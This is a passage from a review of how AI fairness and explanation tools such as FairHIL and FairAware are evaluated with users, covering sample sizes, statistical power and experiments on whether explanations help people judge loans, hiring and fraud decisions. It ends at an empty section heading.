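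Students are a poor substitute for professional auditors, who know their company's rules, may work on one system for weeks and have to defend their findings. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that students may work differently. Their study found no significant difference between students and experts in where their ideas came from, but four experts are too few to rule out a difference. One expert relied mainly on looking at the pictures, and said that starting with the AI's guidance might have meant missing what the pictures showed.

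The problem is greater in Gu's study. The researchers wanted to learn how people who build models reason about bias, but they excluded anyone with deep knowledge of bias or the datasets. Their results show how beginners respond to recommendations, but a data scientist might find Silva's causal graph less confusing or distrust an automatic answer sooner.

Students also bring a limited range of experience. All the Vipera participants were in their twenties, so they might not have noticed a stereotyped picture of old age.

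### Where professionals and lay people agree

The bank's loan officers were mainly concerned about affordability, which was also the most common answer among the 388 people online. Professionals and lay people also worry about many of the same features. Luo's participants most often chose gender, age and foreign-worker status, which are the usual choices of AI experts. At least 20 of the 26 participants chose each one.

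The groups differ most in which measures they use, but they also had different options:

| Group | Criteria they favoured | What they could choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists at the bank | Group measures | Five measures, or their own formula |
| Loan officers at the bank | Affordability, individual applicants | One measure, or their own formula |
| Parents and social workers | The same group measure for each protected feature | Three group measures |
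| 388 lay people online | Affordability, then equality of opportunity | No measures; they answered in their own words |
| 66 lay people online | The same treatment for everyone | A list of statements |
| 26 lay people in person | Counterfactual fairness, their own definitions | Eight measures, or their own definition |

The social workers and parents may have stuck to one measure because they had only three, or because child protection differs from lending. The team had left equal opportunity out of the loan officers' version of FairHIL, so the officers could not have shown a preference for it.

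The default display also seems to affect which features people adjust. In Taka's first study, 39 people changed the weight of car ownership, more than for any other feature, and 23 changed the weight of age. In the second study, the screen showed fairness scores for age, gender and marital status from the start. Age was then the most frequently adjusted feature, with 44 people changing its weight, while 28 changed the weight of car ownership. Only two people removed any of the three default features from the display. The second study also used different applications and live retraining, so the display may not be the only cause.

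The wording of a question can make participants seem to disagree more than they do. Luo and colleagues asked which features were "crucial for assessing AI fairness". Four of the 30 participants listed features that show whether someone can repay, such as the loan amount, and the researchers classed these participants as favouring affordability. The other 26 listed features they did not want the model to discriminate by, such as gender. Sixteen of these 26 explained that features like gender have nothing to do with repaying a loan. These 16 may have agreed with the first four that ability to repay should decide who gets a loan, but understood the question as asking which features the model should not use.

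Researchers could test this by giving loan officers, data scientists and loan applicants the same applications on the same screen. They would ask half of each group which features should affect the decision, and the other half which should not. If the three groups still differed in the same way under both questions, the cause would more likely be their work and experience than the wording or the interface.

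## What a small sample can show

The number of loan officers, data scientists and applicants such a test would need depends on what the researchers want to learn. A few people can reveal that a label is confusing. Covering the range of opinions in a profession usually takes more people, and estimating what share of the profession holds each opinion takes far more. Many studies try to do all three with one sample.

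### The usual numbers

FairHIL's 17 participants are typical of the field. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined every paper from the 2014 CHI conference. The median user study had 18 participants, the most common number was 12, and 70% of studies had fewer than 30. In-person usability tests and in-person interview studies each averaged 16.

*What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021), a survey of research on technology for disabled and older people, found a median of 18 participants per paper. The median for specialists was 7, because they often act as advisers.

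More recent figures are higher, but they come from statistical studies, so they do not show that samples in interview or think-aloud studies have grown. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) analysed 599 CHI papers from 2019 to 2023 that used statistical tests and reported effect sizes. The median sample was 50 when researchers compared separate groups and 28.5 when the same people tried every version.

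Caine warns that a common sample size is not necessarily a suitable one. Researchers can calculate how many people they need to detect an effect of a given size, but Ortloff and colleagues cite a count in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI included this calculation.

### Finding problems

Small samples are best at finding faults in a design. If each user has a probability *p* of revealing a problem, the probability that one user does not reveal it is 1 − *p*, and the probability that none of *n* users does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding the problem is therefore

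1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to data from user tests and expert inspections of 11 interfaces. On average, one user or expert had a 0.31 probability of finding a given problem, so five would find 84% of such problems. This is the main source of the popular rule that five users are enough.

| Chance that one user reveals the problem | 3 users | 5 users | 8 users | 17 users |
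|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 67% | 84% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.10 | 27% | 41% | 57% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 23% | 34% | 58% |

Five of the eight loan officers in the FairHIL sessions misunderstood "target". If that is the true rate, there was a 95% chance that at least one of the first three would misunderstand it. But if only one loan officer in ten thought that the red dots in the comparison chart marked risky applicants, when they mark rejected ones, there would be a 43% chance that none of the eight participants made this mistake.

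Researchers can use their own sessions to estimate how many problems they have not yet found. If one session reveals 10 problems on average and a pair of sessions reveals 17 different ones, Nielsen and Landauer's method puts the chance that a session reveals any given problem at *p* = 2 − 17/10 = 0.3. The total is then about 10 / 0.3 = 33 problems. Nielsen and Landauer found such estimates very unreliable with two or three users but reasonably stable with six or more.

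### Why five users may not be enough

The formula assumes that sessions are independent, that problems are independent, and that one average probability can stand for all problems. Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others, but thought that an average would still work. Using an average generally overestimates the share of problems found. Suppose each user has a 0.52 probability of finding each of half the problems and a 0.10 probability for each of the rest, which also averages 0.31. Five users would find 97% of the easy problems but only 41% of the hard ones, or 69% overall instead of the 84% the formula predicts.

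The average also varies widely between products, from 0.12 to 0.58 in Nielsen and Landauer's data. The lowest value came from a set of office programs in which 15 people revealed 145 problems. Only one person encountered each of 76 of these problems, which suggests that many more remained. After weighing costs against benefits, Nielsen and Landauer suggested different numbers of test users for different projects, rather than five for every project: about 7 for a small project, 15 for a medium or large one and 20 for a very large one.

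A particular group of five users may miss many problems, even when five users are enough on average. In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), 60 people tested a product and the researchers drew random sets of participants from the results. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, and others found only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of twenty found 95%.

When the research firm UIE tested an online music shop, the first five users revealed only 35% of the problems the firm had found. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.08 that one user will reveal a given problem. UIE estimated that the site had more than 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 tests. It attributed the difference from earlier research to the complexity of shopping sites. FairHIL has seven components and many routes between them, so it may be closer to the music shop than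 to a simple program.

A user test can also find only the problems that its participants and tasks can expose. MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies* applies this limit to the claim that five users find 85% of problems. The FairHIL sessions focused on the dataset tab, so participants had few chances to run into problems specific to the model tab.

Nielsen and Landauer point out that a study finds a problem only if a user experiences it and the researcher notices. The second step is harder with explanation tools. A user who can't find a button stops and complains, but one who misreads a chart may simply carry on, as many of the data scientists in Kaur's study did when planted errors distorted their charts. If the researcher has no correct answer to compare with the user's reading, the chance of noticing the mistake may be close to zero, and extra participants will hardly help.

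Five users can still be a sensible number for one round of testing, especially if the team fixes what it finds and tests again.

### Covering the range of views

Researchers who want to know what opinions people hold, rather than where they get stuck, often keep interviewing until saturation, when further interviews add nothing new. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) noticed that nearly everyone recommended interviewing to saturation but almost nobody said how many interviews it took. They defined saturation as when "new information produces little or no change to the codebook", and tested it on 60 interviews about how women in Ghana and Nigeria talk about sex.

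They analysed the interviews six at a time, starting with the 30 from Ghana:

| Interviews analysed | Codes so far | Share of the Ghana codes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 | 73% |
| 12 | 100 | 92% |
| 30 | 109 | 100% |

The 30 interviews from Nigeria then added only five new codes. Two of these codes applied to women on a university campus who, unlike the other participants, did not call themselves sex workers. More interviews with participants like the others might not have produced those two codes.

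Guest and colleagues asked everyone the same questions in the same order, the women were fairly similar, and the study had a narrow aim. Twelve interviews may not be enough under other conditions, although many researchers have since cited this study as proof that they are. Guest and colleagues also cite an earlier recommendation of six to eight interviews for a homogeneous group, but 12 to 20 when researchers want maximum variety or are looking for evidence against their conclusions.

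Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to the concept of saturation, at least for the reflexive analysis they favour. Saturation implies that transcripts contain a finite set of codes to find, whereas in reflexive analysis another reading can always produce a new interpretation. Researchers therefore cannot calculate in advance when to stop collecting data. Braun and Clarke also think many researchers claim saturation mainly to satisfy reviewers, often without defining it.

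Their objection is strongest for complicated ideas. In a study they describe, Hennink and colleagues distinguished between hearing every issue and fully understanding each one. The researchers conducted 25 interviews and had heard the range of common issues after nine. Some abstract issues took 16 to 24 interviews to understand, and others were still unclear after all 25. A few loan officers may likewise be enough to show that "target" is an unfamiliar word. Understanding when loan officers consider a gap between Italians and foreigners unjust would probably take more people, longer conversations or both.

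FairHIL's sample was probably adequate for studying simple reactions to the interface, since everyone saw the same components and answered similar questions, much as in Guest's interviews. But the study had two professions, so the relevant sample sizes are eight and nine, not 17. The team could have checked whether each group was large enough by counting how many new codes each session added. If the eighth loan officer still raised several new points, the study needed more loan officers.

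### The case for a few experts

In 2016, Malterud and colleagues proposed information power as an alternative to saturation. The more relevant information each participant provides, the fewer participants a study needs. They named five things that affect this number: how narrow the aim is, how closely participants fit it, whether the study builds on established theory, how good the conversations are, and whether the analysis examines a few cases in depth or compares many.

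By these standards, FairHIL's participants fitted the study's aim very well, since they were the people who would use the tool. But the sample was weaker because the aim was broad, covering seven components and two professions in hour-long sessions.

One reason to accept small samples of experts is that experts are hard to recruit. If a study had to include 50 loan officers, it would often use stand-ins or not be run at all. Caine also argues that a sample does not suddenly become valid at some threshold. Each participant adds some value, usually less than the one before, and how many are enough depends on the claim.

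One participant can be enough to disprove a claim about all users. For example, if one loan officer takes "sensitive feature" to mean "important feature", the label is not clear to all loan officers.

One person's experience cannot show why something happened. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues note that the weather expert who struggled with XALIGN's squares had no background in explainable AI. That may be the reason, but only one of the three people lacked that background, so any other difference between that person and the other two could be the cause.

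### Estimating how common something is

Small samples are much worse at showing how common a problem or an opinion is. A finding that five of eight loan officers misunderstood "target" gives a rate of 63%, but the 95% confidence interval for loan officers in general runs from about 24% to 91%.

The lower limit is the share at which five or more people out of eight would misunderstand the word only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the share at which five or fewer would do so only 2.5% of the time. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each in this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The method is called "exact" because it uses the actual probabilities instead of an approximation that works badly for small samples. The intervals for other FairHIL results are also wide:

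| Result | Count | Share | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers who misunderstood "target" | 5 of 8 | 63% | 24–91% |
| Loan officers who misunderstood "sensitive feature" | 4 of 8 | 50% | 16–84% |
| Loan officers who would use the metric builder | 4 of 8 | 50% | 16–84% |
| Data scientists who would use the metric builder | 7 of 9 | 78% | 40–97% |
| Data scientists who would compare applications | 9 of 9 | 100% | 66–100% |

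If all nine data scientists in a study agree, a third of all data scientists could still disagree. Estimating the share who agree to within about 10 percentage points would take nearly 100 people.

Comparisons between the groups are weaker still. Chance could explain why data scientists seem keener on the metric builder, by 78% to 50%. If the two professions were equally keen and 11 of the 17 participants said yes, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time.

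These intervals assume a random sample and account only for chance, not for a vague question or the difficulty of counting mentions in a conversation.

### What "no significant difference" means

Nakao and colleagues found no significant differences between loan officers and data scientists on either questionnaire. They concluded from this and the workload ratings that FairHIL's components were suitable for both groups. A difference is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A difference can fail to meet this standard because it is small or because the study had too few people to detect it.

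Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They often measure differences in standard deviations, which describe how widely answers spread around the average, and call a difference of 0.5 medium. A t-test, the standard way to compare two averages, would detect a medium difference between groups of eight and nine only about one time in six. With groups that small, the true difference would have to be about 1.45 standard deviations for power to reach 80%. Detecting a medium difference with 80% power would take 64 people in each group.

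Suppose the standard deviation of the usefulness ratings is 1.2 points on the seven-point scale. A medium difference would be 0.6 points, and the FairHIL study would probably miss it. If loan officers gave an average rating of 5.6 and data scientists 5.4, the 95% interval for the true difference would run from 1.0 points higher among data scientists to 1.4 points higher among loan officers. The two groups might agree, or one might like the tool considerably more.

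Differences of the size that CHI researchers usually find would also be hard to detect. Ortloff and colleagues calculated from the papers they analysed that a typical medium difference between separate groups was 0.44 standard deviations and a typical large one was 1.09. A study of FairHIL's size would detect the medium difference about one time in seven and the large one only a little more than half the time.

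Significant results from small samples can exaggerate the true difference. With groups of eight and nine people, the observed difference must exceed about 1.04 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, any significant result will therefore be at least twice that size.

To show that two groups hold similar views, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction. If half a point matters, an interval from −1.0 to 1.4 is far too wide to show similarity.

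A small study is more likely to detect a difference between two tools than between two professions, because each participant can try both tools. With 17 people, such a test detects a medium difference about half the time and a large one about 87% of the time. A large difference here means 0.8 standard deviations of the change from one tool to the other. Caine gives a power of 0.49 for a large effect in this design, but that figure matches the calculation for a medium effect.

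### Seventeen people from one bank

All 17 FairHIL participants worked for the same bank, so they were probably more alike than people from different banks. Colleagues follow the same lending rules, attend the same training and use the same forms. If a new tool uses an abbreviation they all know from the bank's own software, interviewing another hundred colleagues won't reveal that it confuses people elsewhere.

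A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10% of the variation in bank staff's opinions comes from differences between banks, and the rest from differences between individuals. For estimating the average opinion across all banks, *n* people from one bank are then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.1)

people chosen independently. Seventeen people from one bank are worth 17 / 2.6, or about 6.5. Even a thousand would be worth fewer than ten, because they could reveal nothing about how other banks differ. Two people from each of eight banks would be worth about 14.5. The 10% is only an illustration, and a study of one bank cannot estimate the true figure.

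The bank also helped to recruit the participants, who were not paid. Recruitment through an employer can unintentionally favour certain people, because managers may ask staff who are helpful and can spare an hour, and employees who distrust AI or the project may decline. Nakao and colleagues do not suggest that the bank chose people who would praise the tool. The workshops also accepted only people fluent in English, which would have excluded some Italian loan officers. Recruiting more people in the same way would narrow the intervals but not remove any such bias.

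Narrow recruitment is common across the field too. Linxen (2021) found that 73% of CHI study findings from 2016 to 2020 were based on Western participants, although Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population. What counts as a fair loan may depend on local law and custom, so professionals in other countries might reject criteria that seemed obvious to FairHIL's participants.

If a bank wants a tool only for its own staff, recruiting within the bank is the right choice. The sample should then vary in ways that matter at that bank. For FairHIL, that could mean including loan officers from large and small branches, new and experienced staff, and some who doubt that the bank needs a fairness tool.

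## Studies that measured understanding and success

Nakao and colleagues did not measure task success because they considered fairness too subjective, so even a larger and more varied sample would not have shown whether FairHIL helped anyone judge fairness better. Other researchers have since tested parts of that task, such as whether people read a fairness measure correctly or can find a bias in the data.

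### Whether fairness is too subjective to score

Researchers can score an answer only if they know which answer is correct, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what is fair. In the FairHIL workshops, two loan officers accepted the figures on foreign applicants but disagreed about whether lower income justified the gap. A score that marked either officer wrong would have measured only whether that officer shared the researchers' opinion.

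But before reaching a verdict, an officer has to read the numbers, find the gap and apply some standard to it. Researchers can score each of these steps without deciding whether the bank is fair:

| Step | Possible test | Successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read a measure | The bank accepts 60% of one group and 45% of another. What is the ratio? | 0.75 |
| Find a bias | Which age group does worst in these data? | The group the researchers put at a disadvantage |
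| Apply a standard consistently | The officer has said that lower income justifies a gap, and now sees a gap between groups with equal incomes. | The officer does not use income to justify it |

Researchers know where the gap is because they planted it, as Kaur and colleagues did with the false ages in their census data. An officer who finds the gap gets full credit, even if the officer then defends it. Researchers should also include data without a planted gap, because otherwise a participant who calls everything biased will get a perfect score.

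Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A verdict that rests on a misread ratio is unreliable whatever one thinks about fairness, but passing does not prove that someone has judged well. An officer who always favours citizens, for example, is perfectly consistent.

Researchers can also choose a standard, such as equal acceptance rates, and measure whether people's decisions come closer to it when they use the tool. The result will not convince someone who rejects the standard, but it is clear what the researchers measured.

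### A hiring tool with known biases

FairAware is a fairness tool for a system that suggests job vacancies to candidates. Verheyden and colleagues tested whether people could use it to read fairness measures and find a bias. The team included Simone Stumpf, who had worked on FairHIL.

The team designed FairAware in regular meetings with an HR company of more than 15,000 employees. Fifteen people also gave interviews or took part in a feedback session, including inclusion experts, HR staff and a job seeker. The participants wanted to run their own searches as well as see ready-made results. When five people tried the prototype, two overlooked a warning that a group was too small for reliable results, so the team hid results for such groups.

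FairAware gives four measures for each group of candidates. Group balance is the gap between the group's rate of vacancy suggestions and the average rate. The impact ratio is the disparate impact ratio relative to the most privileged group. Consistency and counterfactual fairness concern the treatment of individuals.

The tool converts each measure to a common scale on which higher is better, then combines them into an overall fairness score using weights that users choose. If a group's four converted values are 90, 60, 80 and 70, equal weights give a score of 75. Counting the second measure twice lowers the score to (90 + 2 × 60 + 80 + 70) / 5 = 72.

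The home page shows the three groups with the worst overall scores and lets users look up others. On separate pages, users can read explanations of the measures, change the weights or open a causal graph.

Verheyden and colleagues invented 10,000 candidates and 34 vacancies so that they would know which biases the data contained. The system recommends vacancies by fit, the share of required skills that a candidate has. The researchers gave women two fewer skills on average, and did the same to candidates aged 54 and over. A candidate with 9 of 12 required skills has a fit of 0.75, and losing two lowers it to 0.58. Women were also more likely to have a gap in their résumés, and candidates who did not speak the local language were less likely to have a degree. HR staff had described such disadvantages in interviews.

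### The test of understanding

The team recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. The HR employees had to show their expertise by answering at least three of five HR questions correctly. Participants worked alone for about 70 minutes, including a tutorial, two rounds of questionnaires and an average of 17 minutes on three tasks. The tasks were to name the most disadvantaged group for a feature of their choice, set the weights to match their own idea of fairness, and find another feature that might have contributed to the bias.

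Participants took the same nine-question test before and after these tasks. It measured objective understanding (how well people answer questions about a tool) rather than subjective understanding (how well they say they understand it). Participants had to say what an impact ratio of 0.75 means, explain in their own words how the tool calculates the overall score, predict how the score would change if one measure got worse, and read a causal graph.

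The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, less than half a point out of 12.5. The improvement was statistically significant for the whole sample and for job seekers, but not for HR employees. Some of it may have come from taking the same test twice, since there was no comparison group that took both tests without using FairAware in between. However, participants took the first test after the tutorial, so the gain excludes anything they learned from the tutorial.

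The test also measured memory, because participants could not see the dashboard while answering. Two people in the earlier trial had said this made the test hard, and the team decided to keep the dashboard out of sight in the main study too. An HR employee could look up a definition at work, so people might still have been able to use the measures there despite the low scores.

Scores also depended on the type of question. After the tasks, 43 of the 70 participants chose the right meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list. Sixteen of these 43 got no marks on the next question, where they had to explain the impact ratio in their own words, while eight of the other 27 got full marks. People could earn full marks by writing that the ratio compares a group with the most privileged group, even if they did not know what 0.75 meant. The members of the public who designed their own fairness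 tests answered only multiple-choice questions, which may help explain why they did so much better on fairness concepts.

### Feeling of understanding and test scores

Participants also rated their agreement with four statements about how well they understood FairAware. The correlation between these ratings and the second test was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both put people in exactly the same order. With 70 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. Subjective understanding was more closely related to how familiar the material seemed and how hard people found the work:

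| | Correlation with subjective understanding | Correlation with objective understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with fairness measures | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Familiarity with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity with statistics | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | −0.43 | −0.17 |

People who reported a lower workload felt they understood more, but did not score significantly higher on the test. A low workload rating is therefore poor evidence that users have understood a fairness tool.

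Verheyden and colleagues conclude that familiarity increased subjective understanding but not objective understanding. This is a little too strong, because familiarity with graphs was as closely related to test scores as subjective understanding was. The subjective and objective questions also covered different things. One of the four subjective statements was that the participant knew how to get insights from the system despite not understanding exactly how it worked, and someone could truthfully agree with this and still fail the test.

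Two HR employees who had done well on the screening questions felt that they understood the tool but gave superficial answers, such as "because it is very clear" when asked to explain a choice. Others lost marks because they hesitated to answer, even though their other answers were good.

HR employees and job seekers did not differ significantly in workload or either kind of understanding. But with 35 people in each group, the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

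### Finding a bias without understanding it

In the first task, 42 of the 70 participants (60%) correctly named the most disadvantaged group for the feature they had chosen. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the feature ("gender") rather than the group ("female"). Four named the wrong group, and the other ten gave answers that were too vague, named a measure, or said they didn't know. Counting the unclear answers as correct would raise the success rate to 80%.

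Neither kind of understanding predicted success, and neither did workload. Verheyden and colleagues describe time on task as the only significant predictor, with people who spent longer more likely to find the answer, but they also report that successful participants were significantly younger. Giving people more time might not help, because careful people may both take longer and make fewer mistakes.

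Participants could complete this task without understanding any of the four measures. FairAware had calculated a score for each group, so they only had to find the lowest one. Some could have guessed the answer without opening the tool, since many people would expect women or older candidates to be at a disadvantage. Participants also knew from the task that one group was the most disadvantaged. A harder test would include an unexpected bias, such as one against men, and some features with no bias.

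The distinction matters most when someone has to act on the finding. An HR employee who sees that women have the lowest score can report it. But to decide whether a change to the system has solved the problem, the employee also needs to know what the score measures and which weights produced it, because changing the weights can raise the score without helping any women.

### The causal graph again

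All 17 participants in the FairHIL sessions called the causal graph very intuitive. FairAware's graph was much less popular. Sixteen people named it the least helpful part of the tool, and seven named it the most helpful. Only ten people used it to look for the causes of a bias, the task the team had built it for, and they included only two of the seven who found it most helpful. Two others of the seven could not read the graph correctly in the test, while five people who said it was hard to read answered the questions about it correctly.

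The comparison with Verheyden's results shows that people can praise a causal graph without using it or being able to read it, but not that FairHIL's participants misunderstood theirs. FairHIL's graph was on the main screen and had acceptance rates inside the boxes, while FairAware's was on a separate page and showed only how strongly features were related. A researcher also brought up each component in turn with the bank's staff, so they could not ignore the graph as most FairAware users did.

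### Noticing when the AI is wrong

Researchers can measure the success of explanation tools more directly by checking whether people make better decisions, especially when the AI is wrong. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether easier measurements would give the same results. Participants recruited online looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was wrong a quarter of the time. One type of explanation showed four meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

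In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with explanations:

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
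| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The artificial task reversed people's preferences. The more serious problem, in the last row, is that people judging the meals preferred the explanation that made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A team relying on their ratings would have chosen the list of ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can skip explanations that take effort.

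Overall, explanations helped people get 74% of the meals right, compared with 68% when they saw only the AI's answers. But they would have done just as well by always agreeing with the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

A much larger experiment found that explanations can also make people worse at spotting errors. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues asked 8,860 adults to imagine they had applied for credit (*Credit where credit is due*, research note, UK Financial Conduct Authority, 2025). Each participant saw five decisions by an algorithm, three of them wrongful refusals, chose whether to accept or challenge each one, and earned money for correct answers.

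Participants saw one of four explanations. The basic version listed all the data available to the algorithm. A second listed only the features it had used, with their importance and effect. A third combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives the results for the basic version and the change, in percentage points, with each of the others:

| | All available data | Features used | Combination | Combination plus rule |
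|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too much on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which feature mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The participants who saw how the algorithm worked knew more about it and felt more confident, but they challenged fewer of its bad decisions. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule made sense. Testing whether people understand an algorithm therefore cannot replace testing how well they judge its decisions, because people can fully understand a rule and still fail to question it.

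Only the refusal based on wrong data contained an error that participants could check on the screen. The researchers counted the other two refusals as wrong because they predicted that those applicants would not miss a payment. In one, the algorithm based its decision only on debt collection accounts, not on the applicant's income of £180,000. A cautious lender might still have refused, so the score partly measures agreement with the researchers. However, all four groups judged the same cases, so this cannot explain why they performed differently.

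*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four styles of explanation by having 288 people, mostly unfamiliar with lending, decide eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and general accuracy, and the rest also saw one explanation: similar applications, the contribution of each feature, a rule, or counterfactuals (altered versions of the application that would have changed the outcome).

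Cau and Spano write in their summary that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but the evidence is weak. They had planned to accept only results with a p-value below 0.01, and this one was 0.015. They found no significant differences when they compared the six groups directly. The evidence about opinions is better. Participants found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than feature contributions, even though they were no less accurate when using counterfactuals.

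Participants also relied more on the AI when it reported high confidence, and found those decisions easier. They got more of the high-confidence cases right, although the AI was right in only two of those four cases, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. How easy a decision felt was a poor guide to whether they should trust the AI.

### Seeing unfairness and acting on it

People can also recognise that a model is unfair and still follow it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), 350 people recruited online judged whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The researchers had trained the model to be biased against women. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time, a ratio of 0.67 between women and men. Some participants saw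 each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's college instead, and the model was biased against women's colleges.

About 60% of participants also saw a chart of how each feature had affected the prediction. When the chart included gender, they were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. But they also accepted fewer women than participants without the chart did, so their decisions were less equal. When the bias worked through the college, the chart did not help people notice the bias and again made their decisions less equal. Participants still treated men and women more equally than the model did on its own.

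After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. They also told some participants which colleges mostly women attend. Among people who saw charts that included colleges, these disclosures led to more equal decisions. But the decisions of people who had both the charts and the disclosures were not significantly more equal than those of people who had neither, so the disclosures seem to have done little more than undo the harm from the charts.

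The charts raised participants' accuracy, but this is less of a benefit than it seems. Goyal and colleagues had added invented genders to real loan records so that women were less likely than men to have repaid on time. They took this pattern into account when estimating accuracy, so participants who followed the model's bias would tend to score higher. A study that measured only accuracy might have concluded that the explanations worked.

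With ten applicants, one decision can change a participant's ratio considerably. Agreeing with every prediction gives a ratio of 0.67, and disagreeing with just one to accept a third woman raises it to 1. The average over many people is therefore informative, but one person's ratio is a poor measure of how fair that person is.

In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) scored the models people built instead of the decisions they made. They gave 34 non-experts ten minutes to build the best possible model for approving mortgages. Half saw a warning when they selected race, gender or ethnicity as a feature and, after training, a chart of how often the model approved qualified applicants in each group.

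With the warning and chart, people used an average of 1.1 of the three sensitive features, compared with 2.4 in the other group. The largest gap in approval rates between groups of qualified applicants averaged 4.7 percentage points, compared with 14.2. Yet people who saw the warning and chart rated their models as slightly less acceptable for real loan decisions (3.1 out of 7, against 3.6), though this difference could be due to chance. Li and Toxtli-Hernández suggest that seeing the gaps made people more cautious. A designer relying only on those ratings might have removed the warning and chart, even though they made the models fairer.

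The researchers excluded 14 of the 48 people they recruited for the experiment, and the warning may have made it obvious to participants what the researchers hoped to see. They tested the warning and the chart together, so it is unclear which one made the difference.

### Professionals doing their own work

In these experiments, only the HR employees in the FairAware study were recruited for their professional expertise. They worked with invented data, and their answers had no consequences. The best evidence on professionals' own decisions comes from fraud analysts.

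In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three analysts to accept or decline real transactions from an online retailer, which knew which ones had been fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also a model's fraud score, and finally also an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

Half the transactions in the experiment were fraudulent, whereas Amarasinghe's team used the true rate of 15% when they repeated it. The last column of the table estimates the analysts' accuracy at that rate, assuming that they would catch the same share of frauds and wrongly decline the same share of honest customers:

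| What the analysts saw | Accuracy in the experiment | Seconds per transaction | Estimated accuracy with 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 | 77% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 72% |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 80% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 78% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 79% |

With the data alone, for example, the analysts caught 36% of the frauds and wrongly declined 16% of the honest transactions. If 150 of 1,000 transactions were fraudulent, they would miss about 96 frauds and wrongly decline about 134 honest transactions. That is about 230 errors, an accuracy of about 77%.

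In the experiment, the analysts were most accurate without help from the model. At the realistic fraud rate, all three explanations give higher accuracy, because analysts who saw them declined fewer honest customers, who are more common at that rate. But an analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate without catching any fraud. Simple accuracy is therefore a poor measure of success for this job, and Amarasinghe and colleagues had good reason to weigh each error by its cost to the merchant.

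Jesus and colleagues also compared explanations with the data alone and with the data and score, and in both cases the effects on accuracy were too small to rule out chance. The analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The clearest finding is that the analysts worked faster when they saw the score, with or without an explanation.

The analysts rated LIME worst for helping them decide faster, and they were slowest when using it. They rated TreeInterpreter the most useful but were least accurate with it, though again the differences in accuracy could be chance. Analysts often cannot tell whether a decision was right until a customer reports a fraud, although they can feel how long it took.

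Agreement between the analysts was no better a guide. They agreed with each other most when they used LIME, but this may be because they kept seeing the same reason, since LIME put the same feature in 90% of its explanations.

These two experiments are the strongest of their kind because the analysts did their usual job and the researchers knew the right answers. But both used the same three analysts. Testing them on thousands of transactions would make the results for these three more precise without showing how other fraud analysts work.

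### What scores miss

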